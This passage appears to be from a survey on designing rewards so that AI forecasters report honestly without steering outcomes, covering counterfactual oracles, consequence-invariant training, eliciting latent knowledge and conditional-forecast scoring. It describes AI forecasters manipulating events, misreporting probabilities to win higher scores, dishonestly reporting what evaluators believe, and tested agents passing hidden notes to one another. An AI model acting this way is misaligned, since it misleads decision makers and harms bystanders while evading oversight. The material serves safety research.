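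The company with a profit of 6 shows how much this can matter. An investor who reads the forecast wants to know what the company will make now that the forecast is public, which is 7.8. If the oracle had announced 10.5, the company would have made 10.5. The forecast of 6 is honest, but it describes what the company would have made if nobody had read it.

That may be the right world to describe in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people ask about future risks so that they can stop the predictions from coming true. A city deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs to know how bad the flood would be if it did nothing. The objection is stronger when people want to know what will actually happen. Heitzig would give them a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

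### Scoring before the effects arrive

A forecast cannot affect an outcome that is recorded before anyone has had time to react to the forecast. If a statistical office has already collected last month's prices and will publish the inflation rate tomorrow, the AI can forecast that rate with little risk of changing it, provided it cannot alter the data. A short time between forecast and outcome helps less where people react quickly, as traders can respond to a forecast in seconds.

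The AI must also care only about the score for its current answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke require this of another design, an oracle limited to a short list of safe-looking answers. If the oracle cared about its rewards over many questions, it might give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together. Similarly, an AI that forecasts tomorrow's prices every day could use today's forecast to make next week's prices easier to predict.

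### Consequence-invariant training

A reward encourages an AI to steer an outcome only if the AI can affect that outcome and the outcome then affects the reward. The counterfactual oracle removes the first effect in the cases used for scoring. Bengio and colleagues propose removing the second. Their "Scientist AI" would learn from a fixed dataset and be trained towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a starting distribution, called the prior, on the data.

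The main rule is that developers may not reward or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the procedure for updating the model, and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers may add those consequences to a larger dataset for a later model, but only as ordinary observations.

The formal version uses relabellings of the future. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For a predictor Q, let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. The training objective J must then satisfy

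J(σQ) = J(Q)

and training must be as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, training therefore cannot favour a predictor that tends to bring about one of them over its mirror image, which tends to bring about the other.

One example is a number that moves one step left or right at each turn. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true one. A predictor could drive the number towards +10 by announcing 0.75 whenever it was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.75 at −5 must announce 0.25 at +5. The predictor aiming for +10 announces 0.75 at both, so it is not consequence-invariant. However, a predictor that pushes the number towards 0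 from both sides does satisfy consequence invariance, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained predictor usually is not, because it makes lopsided mistakes. They therefore impose the requirement on the training instead. They consider this requirement strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and leave its exact relationship to the informal rule for future work.

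### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. In their design, a guardrail withholds any answer if the predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the odds of the harm above a set threshold, compared with never answering. The bound is

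probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The random predictors that exist before training can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share of any group. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so the overall share is too.

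The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. R may be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call this only an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence. A trained network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a single learned tendency to underrate the harm of flattery could produce thousands of them.

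The main reason to expect a small C is that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. They could still become more common by accident if they share some other feature that training favours. Nobody can currently compute C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training scores, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

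The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate assumption, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk might together add too much. The prior and the data must be neutral, since someone could choose them so that an accurate predictor does harm. The bound does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by a lack of data.

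### The replies to objections

One objection is that any sufficiently capable system trained to reduce prediction errors will learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never measures errors on events that the deployed predictor could have influenced. This answers the concern about the reward, but a system might still acquire goals that nobody rewarded. They rely on the bound to address that possibility, so their reply is only as strong as the argument that C and R are small.

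Another objection is that a prediction may become false once people hear it. The predictor therefore answers questions like "What would the probability be if the announced answer were q?" Separate software looks for a value of q that would still be correct once announced, and if there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, if predicting a bank run would cause one and predicting no run would prevent it, those rules would determine which prediction is announced, and the predictor would have no say. In *The Scientist AI*, a less technical account of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

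A third objection is that a system's answers may not match what it believes. Bengio and colleagues would require the system to explain its predictions through statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, so that a false explanation would tend to be inconsistent. They accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

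### Outcomes that nobody can check

Some outcomes that an AI cannot influence are still impossible to score because nobody observes them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this problem with causal influence diagrams, which add the AI's decisions and its reward to the kind of diagram described above. In one example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make a good guess. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so no arrow can lead directly from it to the reward.

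The reward must instead depend on what an evaluator believes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable, and truthful if it is correct. They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers might seem to be enough.

Their other theorems show that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that earns the highest possible reward, in training and under any change of conditions, is dishonest because it reports what the evaluator would believe. A risk remains even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of programs as working or faulty. An AI that reports the truth and one that predicts the engineer's labels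 earn the same reward, and they differ only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce either.

This result concerns certainty and does not establish how likely the dishonest system is. A method that examined the model's internals as well as its behaviour might avoid the problem. In OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge, a model trained on flawed feedback still became more honest, perhaps because it had not learned exactly which lies the judge would accept.

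### When the AI knows more about its influence than its overseers do

Overseers often cannot see everything an AI can influence. The causal test is only as reliable as its diagram, which the designer draws from what people know. A more capable AI may know of a path that they have missed, such as a fault in the scoring software or a reader who always acts on the AI's reports.

The designer can look for unknown paths of influence by running an experiment that randomly selects which reports people see and compares what happens afterwards. Small effects are hard to detect this way. If 60 per cent of forecasts end in a recorded storm, reliably detecting a shift of one percentage point would take about 38,000 forecasts in each group. The earlier bound showed that the gain from such a slight influence is also small, but the designer needs to know that the influence could not be larger. An experiment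 reveals only the influence that the AI exerted during the experiment.

Asking the AI does not solve the problem either, because it may have a reason to lie. In the storm example, if the AI convinced the designer that it could not affect the fair, it might receive a score for the whole table, which would reward steering. Nobody could check its claim without already knowing how to find the path.

Overseers can also see a path of influence and fail to recognise it. According to Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, agents being tested at OpenAI discovered as early as May 2026 that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, although they were supposed to work independently. A team at the company noticed some of this communication late that month but did not understand its significance, and the evaluations continued until July.

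## What is lost by leaving steerable outcomes out

A designer who scores only outcomes the AI cannot influence gives up information, and the simplest way to measure the loss is to count the free numbers in a report. A full report on the storm and the fair contains three, and scoring the storm alone keeps one. If the AI's influence follows the narrow pattern that leaves the contrast unchanged, the designer can keep two.

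Counting treats every number as equally useful. A farmer deciding whether to bring in the harvest needs only the chance of a storm, while someone else may need only the other two numbers.

### What the missing numbers are worth in a decision

Suppose the owner of an indoor market has to decide on Friday whether to hire extra staff for Saturday. If the storm comes and the town cancels its fair, crowds move indoors and hiring gains the owner 1 (say, $1,000). Otherwise the extra staff have nothing to do and hiring loses the owner 1. If p is the probability of both a storm and a cancellation, hiring gains 2p − 1 on average, so the owner should hire if p is above 0.5.

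The chance of a storm is 0.60, but the town council is equally likely to be cautious or stubborn. A cautious council would cancel in 90 per cent of storms and a stubborn one in 30 per cent. The AI knows which kind the council is, but the owner does not.

| Council | Chance of a storm | p | Average gain from hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Stubborn | 0.60 | 0.18 | −0.64 |

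With a full report, the owner hires only if the council is cautious. This gains 0.08 half the time, or 0.04 on average. A report on the storm alone is 0.60 in both cases, so the owner has to rely on the average p of 0.36. Hiring would then lose 0.28 on average, so the owner never hires and gains nothing. Leaving the fair out of the report therefore costs the owner 0.04, or $40 a week.

The contrast might recover this loss. Suppose either council has a 0.08 probability of cancelling without a storm. The contrast is then 0.46 for a cautious council and 0.10 for a stubborn one, and an owner who knows the 0.08 figure can work out p exactly. An owner who doesn't know it and sees a contrast of 0.46 can infer only that p is between 0.46 and 0.60, which may not be enough to justify hiring.

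The farmer loses nothing when the report leaves out the fair. If harvesting early earns a when a storm comes and b when it does not, its expected value is 0.60a + 0.40b, whatever the town does. The expected value of each of the farmer's other options also depends only on the chance of a storm, so the best option is the same under any two tables that share that chance. Someone who does care about the fair can also lose nothing. If idle staff cost the owner 2 instead of 1, hiring would pay only if p were above two thirds. Since p cannot exceed the 0.60 chance of a storm, the owner would never hire and would gain nothing from the full report.

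### Comparing reports for every decision

The figure of 0.04 depends on the owner's stakes. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an experiment as anything that produces a result whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the statistician achieve every combination of expected losses that the other allows.

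Two experiments can be compared without checking every possible decision, which would be impossible. The first is at least as useful as the second if someone who sees only the first's result can imitate the second, by processing that result and perhaps rolling dice, without knowing the true state. That person can always produce the imitation and act on it. Blackwell proved the converse for two possible states, showing that if one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision, its result can be used to imitate the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves the general equivalence without requiring a finite number of possible results.

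Anyone who has the full report on the storm and the fair can get the storm report from it by adding up the table's top row. But a reader who has only the number 0.60 can't work out what kind of council the town has, and so can't recover the full report. If the AI's beliefs and conduct stay the same, then, no reader does better with the storm report alone.

Many pairs of reports cannot be ranked this way. The farmer would rather know the chance of a storm, while someone selling ice cream at the fair would rather know the chance of cancellation, and in general neither number can be calculated from the other. A designer choosing between two safe scores may therefore need to know who will use the forecasts.

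### Comparing the records behind the payments

The designer also has to choose which records to base the reward on. In Azrieli and colleagues' ranking, one set of trusted data dominates another if it can elicit everything the other can. A set always dominates if it is more informative in Blackwell's sense, but it can also dominate when it isn't.

In both rankings, the probability of each result in the dominated data must be a weighted sum of the probabilities of results in the other data. The rankings differ only in which weights they allow. Blackwell's ranking requires the weights to be probabilities, so that someone with the other data could imitate the dominated data by randomizing. Elicitation allows any weights, including negative ones, because payments can be negative.

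For example, suppose the drug helps a fraction θ of patients and a coin toss replaces 10 per cent of the test results. The recorded success rate is then 0.05 + 0.9θ. A clean test that pays the company $1 for a success and nothing for a failure gives it an expected payment of θ dollars. The noisy test is less informative, but the regulator can still match that expected payment by paying about $1.06 for a recorded success and charging about $0.06 for a recorded failure. If the regulator cannot charge the company, it cannot match the expected payment exactly.

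Another of the paper's examples shows that a single observation can be enough to elicit a whole probability distribution. An analyst has a belief about how many tanks an enemy owns, and the tanks carry serial numbers starting from 1. The scorer will see the serial number of one tank chosen at random. To elicit the probability that there are at most two tanks, the scorer sets f to 1 if the serial number is 1 or 2, −2 if it is 3, and 0 if it is higher. With one or two tanks, f is always 1. With N tanks, where N is 3 or more, the average of f is (1 + 1 − 2)/N = 0. The analyst's expected value of f is therefore their probability that there are at most two tanks, and the reward 2rf − r², where r is the analyst's report, elicits it. Similar rewards for every other number of tanks elicit the whole distribution, even though one serial number gives little information about the total.

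If the designer blurs the record of the fair instead of ignoring it, the incentive for honesty weakens as much as the incentive to steer. Suppose the scorer replaces the town's decision with a coin toss 10 per cent of the time and applies the Brier score to the result. The penalty for misstating the chance of cancellation falls by 19 per cent, and so does the gain from any given amount of steering. Larger rewards would restore both. The coin toss in the contrast example removed the incentive to steer only because steering did not change the recorded probabilities.

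### Why the AI would stop investigating

The example so far assumes that the AI knows what kind of council the town has. In practice, it might have to search local news or read old minutes to find out, and developers often limit how much computing time a system can use. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) points out that even a proper scoring rule may offer too small a reward to justify the effort of research.

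The best expected score, G, determines how much research pays. In Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, the gain from research is

average of G after the research − G before it

If the designer scores the AI only on the storm, learning about the council leaves the AI's belief about the storm at 0.60. G does not change, so the gain is zero, and the AI has no reason to research the council even if doing so takes very little effort.

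Under the quadratic score for the full table, G is 0.296 for an AI that does not know whether the council is cautious or stubborn. It rises to 0.404 if the AI learns that the council is cautious and to about 0.318 if it learns that the council is stubborn. The average gain is about 0.065, so researching the council is worthwhile if the effort it takes is worth less than that.

However, the designer cannot reward this research without also rewarding steering. Suppose research would move the AI's belief from P to either P + d or P − d, with equal probability, and the AI could also bring about either belief by steering. The gain from research is then

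½[G(P + d) − G(P)] + ½[G(P − d) − G(P)]

The two brackets, about 0.108 and 0.022 in this example, are the gains from steering in each direction. The gain from research is their average, so steering in the better direction gains at least as much.

Steering can also make research unnecessary. If the AI persuades the town to cancel regardless of the weather, G rises from 0.296 to 0.52 without the AI learning anything about the council. That gain of 0.224 is more than three times the gain from research. Scoring the full table might therefore lead the AI to make the town more predictable instead of becoming better informed.

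The contrast is an exception because research can move the AI's belief in a direction that steering cannot. Learning about the council changes only the chance of cancellation in a storm. If the AI can steer only by moving equal amounts of probability in both rows, then under the reward for the contrast it gains about 0.032 on average from research and nothing from steering.

### Stronger rewards for research

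*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the rule that rewards research most when every score must be between 0 and 1. The question was prompted by peer grading, where students could assess each other's work without much effort.

For a yes/no event that starts at even odds, one of the best scoring rules gives 1 if the result the forecaster names as more likely happens and 0 if it doesn't. Liu and Saona apply this rule to an analyst whose research will change a project's chance of success from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25. The research raises the analyst's expected score by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75, but by only about 0.06 under the Brier score. The ratio between these gains grows when the research is less informative. If the probability moves only to 0.55 or 0.45, the gains are 0.05 and 0.0025.

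The right-or-wrong score works well for encouraging research on the storm, but it also gives a larger reward for steering, so it is a poor choice for questions about the fair. Adding a small amount of the Brier score also gives the AI a reason to report the exact probability.

When an AI is scored on several questions, averaging the scores can leave it little reason to do research. Suppose it faces ten yes/no questions at even odds, and one round of research has an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing each answer. If the reward is the average of ten right-or-wrong scores, the research raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.55. Li and colleagues show that letting the forecaster choose which question counts is often much better. In this example, the research has a 65 per cent chance of revealing at least one answer, so it raises the expected score to about 0.83. But if the AI can steer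 the outcome of even one question, it can make that answer certain, choose that question and score 1 without doing any research.

### Competition between tasks

Rewarding one task can also reduce an agent's work on another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the objection that paying teachers by test scores would lead them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests do not measure. Similarly, an AI with a fixed number of searches would use them all on the weather if only the storm forecast earned a reward.

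In their model, an employer can measure one task but not another. If the agent does not mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × displacement

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose each additional search about the weather displaces half a search about the council, and searches about the council are three times as valuable. The formula then gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so any positive reward for the storm forecast would do more harm than good. But displacement can be negative. If studying the weather makes it easier to predict the council's decision, rewarding the storm forecast indirectly encourages useful work on the fair, which raises the best reward.

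Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A bonus would draw the builder's attention away from courtesy, careful work and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. If these are essential and the builder can shift attention freely between tasks, a fixed fee is best. They assume that builders will do some work without a bonus and will divide their time as the homeowner asks. An AI with a fixed reward might do the same if earlier training had made it follow instructions, but the reward would not ensure this.

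They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could reward one system for forecasting the storm and give a second system a fixed reward for studying the council. The second system would have no incentive to investigate, but it would no longer have an incentive to neglect the fair in favor of the storm.

Leaving a question out can also free some of the reward for other questions. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study an agent that chooses which tasks to work on when its total score must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose investigating a yes/no question takes effort worth 0.1 points and has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the answer. The smallest rewards that make this worthwhile are 0.4 for a correct answer, 0.2 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A designer who drops a question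 about the fair can use that 0.4 to encourage research on something the AI cannot influence.

### Steerable questions are often the ones people ask

The most serious objection to leaving out steerable outcomes is that they are often the ones people most want to know about, such as whether a bank will survive, a product will sell or a new policy will work. Human decisions affect all of these, so a forecast that people trust can affect them too. As more people rely on an AI system, it will be able to influence more outcomes. A developer who excluded all of them might be left with little more than questions about the weather and about statistics that someone has already collected.

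One reply is that the people overseeing the AI can work out the missing probability themselves. If the market owner knows from past years that the council cancels in 90 per cent of storms, the AI only has to supply the chance of a storm. When that chance is 0.60, the chance of cancellation is 0.60 times 0.9, or 0.54, so hiring is worthwhile. By the same calculation, the owner would hire in any week when the chance of a storm was above about 56 per cent.

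This works only if the overseers know enough about how the steerable outcome depends on the unsteerable one. Suppose the owner guesses the kind of council correctly with probability q, whichever kind it is. After guessing "cautious", the owner believes that p is 0.18 + 0.36q, which is above 0.5 only if q is above about 0.89. A guess that is right 80 per cent of the time is therefore worth nothing in this decision, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.004, a tenth of the full report's value. Past records can also become misleading if the AI has some other reason to influence the council.

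Another reply is that losing some information is acceptable if steering would do more damage. In the market example, the full report is worth 0.04. If steering the town's decision does harm of 1, scoring the full table does more harm than good if it causes the AI to steer more than one decision in 25. If the harm is 1,000 times as large, as it might be with a bank run, the threshold falls to one decision in 25,000.

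The harm must include effects on people who never read the forecast. If the AI persuaded the town to cancel every fair, p would rise to 0.60 and the owner would gain 0.20 a week by hiring, five times the value of an honest full report. The owner might welcome such a forecaster, but the town would lose its fair even on the 40 per cent of Saturdays without a storm.

When steering could do little harm, ignoring the steerable outcome completely may be too cautious. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating a performance measure, the best incentive balances that waste against the useful work the incentive encourages. A designer could accept a little steering of film ratings in exchange for better forecasts of them. But the designer would need to estimate how much the AI would steer, and the AI may know more about that than anyone else.

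## Conditioning on the steerable variable instead of ignoring it

A designer can ask what will happen under each possible value of a steerable variable, instead of leaving that variable out of the score. For example, a city considering a flood barrier might ask an AI system how likely serious damage is with the barrier and without it, then make the choice itself. The two answers form a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one variable for each possible value of another. Climate scientists do the same when they project global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. Below, X is the steerable variable, such as the city's decision, and Y is the outcome people want to know about.

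### When conditioning removes the forecast's influence

Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if an AI puts the probability of many cases above 0.5. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. If the AI announces a probability of 0.9, there will be few cases, and if it announces 0.2, there will be many. Whatever probability it announces, the forecast turns out to be false.

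If the policy makers ask for the probability of many cases with distancing and the probability without it, the AI can correctly answer 0 and 1, respectively. The policy makers compare the two and choose distancing, and both answers would have been correct whatever they chose.

In their first theorem, Boeken and colleagues prove when conditioning on X works, using a causal diagram like the one in the test for unsteerable outcomes. If X blocks every path between the forecast and Y, the probability of Y given X is the same whatever the AI reports, so exactly one conditional forecast is correct. If X leaves any path unblocked, at least one possible world consistent with the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

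An alarming forecast might lead people to stay at home whatever the government decides, and so affect the outcome without going through X. The designer can deal with this by including the public's behaviour in X, since X can consist of several variables.

Conditioning can also let the AI influence a probability it otherwise couldn't. In the storm example, the AI cannot influence the weather, but it can lower the chance of a storm *given a cancellation* from 0.87 to 0.60 by persuading the town to cancel its fair every time. The theorem's condition fails because the weather affects the town's decision, so the designer should ask for the unconditional chance of a storm.

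X must also be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for predictions about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. If the AI predicts that they will not enjoy the meal, the diner might order something cheap, so the forecast still affects the outcome.

### Why a score for accuracy still fails

A conditional forecast contains several numbers, but we can check only one against what happens. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives the forecaster a new way to steer. In an example Boeken and colleagues adapt from theirs, a company can choose plan A, which would succeed with probability 0.5, or plan B, which would succeed with probability 0.25. It asks an AI for both probabilities, chooses the plan with the higher one, and rewards the AI using the Brier score for its forecast about that plan.

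| Report for plan A | Report for plan B | Plan chosen | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 |

The AI does better by talking down plan A, because plan B's result is easier to predict. The company ends up with a plan that is half as likely to succeed. Its records will show an accurate forecast for plan B, but it will never find out that the forecast for plan A was false.

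Hudson gives an example with higher stakes, in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk, which extra care would reduce to 20 per cent. If the unit asks for a single number, the AI gets its highest expected score by reporting exactly 70 per cent. The patient then gets no extra care, and the true risk is 90 per cent. If the unit instead asks for the risk with and without extra care, honest answers lead it to provide the care, and the AI expects a Brier score of −0.16. The AI can raise its expected score to −0.09 by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, which leads the unit to withhold it.

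Even the forecast that the company checks can be false. Suppose the company chooses plan B only if the AI reports at most 0.4 for plan A and at least 0.4 for plan B. Reporting 0.4 for both earns the AI −0.21 on average. This is worse than an honest forecast of plan B would earn if the company chose that plan, but better than the −0.25 the AI would earn by being honest about both plans.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem about ordinary scoring rules applied to the forecast for whichever value of X occurs. It covers any rule that gives an honest forecast of some hard-to-predict outcome a lower score than a slightly false forecast of an easier one. The Brier score is such a rule, as the scores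 of −0.25 and −0.21 show. Under any such rule, X can respond to forecasts in a way that rewards dishonesty, even about the value of X that occurs and even if X blocks every path from the forecast to Y.

The theorem applies both when the forecast fully determines X and when every value of X keeps some chance of occurring whatever the AI reports. Occasional random choices are therefore not enough to restore honesty. If the company in the last example ignores the forecasts a third of the time and picks a plan at random, honest forecasts score about −0.24, while reporting 0.4 for both plans gets a higher score of about −0.22.

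The theorem still leaves room for rewards that use more information than one forecast and one outcome.

### Random choice with weighted scores

Random choice works if the designer also adjusts the scores. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a method in which the decision maker gives every option some chance of being selected, and these chances may depend on the forecasts. The decision maker draws an option at random, scores the forecast for that option, and divides the score by the chance that option had of being drawn.

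If option i has a chance dᵢ and the forecast for it has an expected score Sᵢ, the AI's overall expected score is

d₁ × S₁/d₁ + d₂ × S₂/d₂ + … = S₁ + S₂ + …

The chances cancel out, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. It does best by maximising every Sᵢ, which requires an honest forecast for every option.

Suppose the company chooses the plan that looks better with 95 per cent probability. Honest reports have a total expected score of −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44. If the AI lowers its report for plan A to 0.2, plan B becomes the likely choice, but the expected score for plan A falls to −0.34 and the total to −0.53. The company now chooses plan A only 5 per cent of the time, but when it does, it multiplies the penalty by 20.

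Chen and colleagues prove that an AI can be strictly rewarded for honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker will never choose an option, the AI's beliefs about it cannot affect the payment it expects from any report, so no payment can strictly reward it for reporting those beliefs truthfully. They also show that the decision maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. Choosing an option that had a one-in-a-thousand chance multiplies the score by 1,000.

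This method gets more honest information than any other single-forecaster method described here, but it can be expensive or unethical. If the intensive care unit withheld extra care from one patient in 20 at random, the average risk of death for this type of patient would rise from 20 to 23.5 per cent. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible option just because a lottery selected it, and may not know the exact probability they give each option. Training an AI this way would also require enormous amounts of data if some options were very unlikely.

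### Paying the forecaster what the decision maker gains

Another remedy is to reward the AI for how well the decision turns out. Oesterheld and Conitzer take this approach with an expert who recommends an action. When the AI gives conditional forecasts instead, the decision maker takes the option that the forecasts make look best and pays the AI an amount equal to the resulting benefit. If the company gains 1 from a success and nothing from a failure, the AI's expected payment is 0.5 when the company chooses plan A and 0.25 when it chooses plan B, so the AI no longer has a reason to understate plan A's chance of success.

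However, it also has no reason to report the probabilities accurately. Reports of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same choice as 0.5 and 0.25, so they earn the same reward.

Boeken and colleagues show how to add an incentive for accuracy if the designer knows that the options' expected benefits always differ by more than a known amount. The designer scales both the benefit and a strictly proper score to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by that amount, and adds the result to the benefit. The score is then too small to make a worse option the better choice, but only the honest forecast for the chosen option maximizes the expected reward.

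If the added score is too large, it can give the AI a reason to mislead the company. Suppose plan A has an average benefit of 0.60 and ten equally likely outcomes, and plan B has a benefit of 0.50 and only one possible outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quadratic score gives an honest forecaster an average of 0.55 for plan A and 1 for plan B. With a weight of 0.09, just below the 0.10 gap in average benefit, the AI expects a total of about 0.65 if the company chooses plan A and 0.59 if it chooses plan B. With a weight of 0.5, it expects about 0.88 from plan A and 1 from plan B, so it would mislead the company into choosing plan B.

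If two options might be almost equally good, the designer can't safely assume a gap between them. The limit that Oesterheld and Conitzer proved then applies, so the designer can strictly reward honesty only about the chosen option's expected benefit. In either case, the AI can report anything about the other options that makes them look worse.

The method also requires the designer to measure the benefit. Hudson objects that this measurement is often difficult and can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can report. For example, an AI rewarded according to patients' satisfaction might favour a treatment that made them agreeable. Because the reward deliberately gives the AI a stake in the outcome, its safety depends on how well the designer measures the benefit.

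### Taking unpredictability out of the score

A different approach is to remove the part of the score that makes predictable outcomes attractive. If the AI reports r and the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term is the penalty for a false report. The second depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is, and is why the AI prefers plan B. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the first term, which is the negative of the divergence between the forecast and the true distribution.

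The designer does not know p, but can estimate the divergence by observing several outcomes under the same forecast. For the Brier score, if a fraction m of n independent outcomes are successes, their estimate is

(r − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

Two outcomes are enough. If y₁ and y₂ are each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus the estimate simplifies to

score = −(r − y₁)(r − y₂)

Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the expected score is −(r − p)². An honest forecast (r = p) therefore gets the highest expected score, which is zero however predictable the outcome is.

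The method does not require X to block every path from the forecast to Y, as long as some correct forecast exists. If several forecasts would be true once announced, they all earn zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer one over another.

Under this score, the AI in the intensive care unit neither gains nor loses by claiming that extra care is dangerous. If the unit withholds the care, the false forecast is never tested, and an honest forecast of the 90 per cent risk scores zero. A small reward for each survivor would give the AI a reason to be honest. This requires no gap between the options, because honest forecasts have the same average score for every option.

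The method works for a hospital that treats many similar patients, but not for a city that will build only one flood barrier. A single score is also very noisy. If a plan's true chance of success is 0.5, an honest forecast scores either −0.25 or +0.25 each time, while misreporting the chance as 0.7 lowers the average score by only 0.04.

The outcomes must also stay independent. Suppose an AI could arrange for exactly one patient in each pair to survive. If it reported 0.5, it would score +0.25 every time, even though each patient's chance of survival was still 0.5. An AI that can influence the outcomes other than through X may therefore find a new way to raise its score by steering.

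### Making forecasters compete

Subtracting the wrong amount from the score can create an incentive to steer, even though subtracting the right amount removes it. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who uses prediction markets to choose between two developers. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert who thinks the true chances are 70 and 80 per cent is paid for improving on the current forecast, but only for the developer whom the manager hires. The expert can improve only the forecast for A, so they do best by claiming B is incompetent so that the manager hires A.

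Hudson solves this by comparing each forecaster with others who know just as much. With two forecasters, each one receives

its own score − the other's score

for the option that the decision maker takes. With more than two, the designer subtracts the average of the others' scores. If everyone is honest, everyone gets zero whichever option the decision maker takes. A more predictable option would raise every forecaster's own score by the same amount, so nobody would gain.

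The decision maker also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In the main version, they believe the most favourable forecast for each option and then take the option that looks best. Hudson proves that, if there are at least two forecasters and all of them know the true probabilities, honesty about every option is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and all the forecasts for that option are honest.

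In the choice between the two plans, suppose one AI underrates plan A, reporting 0.2, while the other honestly reports 0.5. The company believes the higher number and chooses plan A, so the dishonest AI loses 0.09 and the honest one gains 0.09. If both report 0.2, the company chooses plan B, but either AI could then gain 0.09 by reporting 0.5 instead. An AI could also get the company to choose plan B by exaggerating its report for that plan to 0.6, but it would lose about 0.12 to a rival that reports 0.25.

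If the company believed the less favourable forecast instead, a single AI could rule out plan A by reporting 0.2, and the lie would never be tested. Averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters if the decision maker maximises expected benefit, but with three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others.

Unlike payment according to benefit, this method only requires the decision maker to rank the forecasts, not to put a number on how good each outcome is. The decision maker can also search a long list by asking the forecasters to compare its two halves, keeping the better half, and repeating. Finding the best of 1,024 options this way takes ten comparisons, which helps with the diner's restaurant problem.

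Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve the result regardless of the decision maker's preferences. So developers should not expect ordinary training for accuracy to produce the same incentives.

### Options that nobody takes and beliefs that differ

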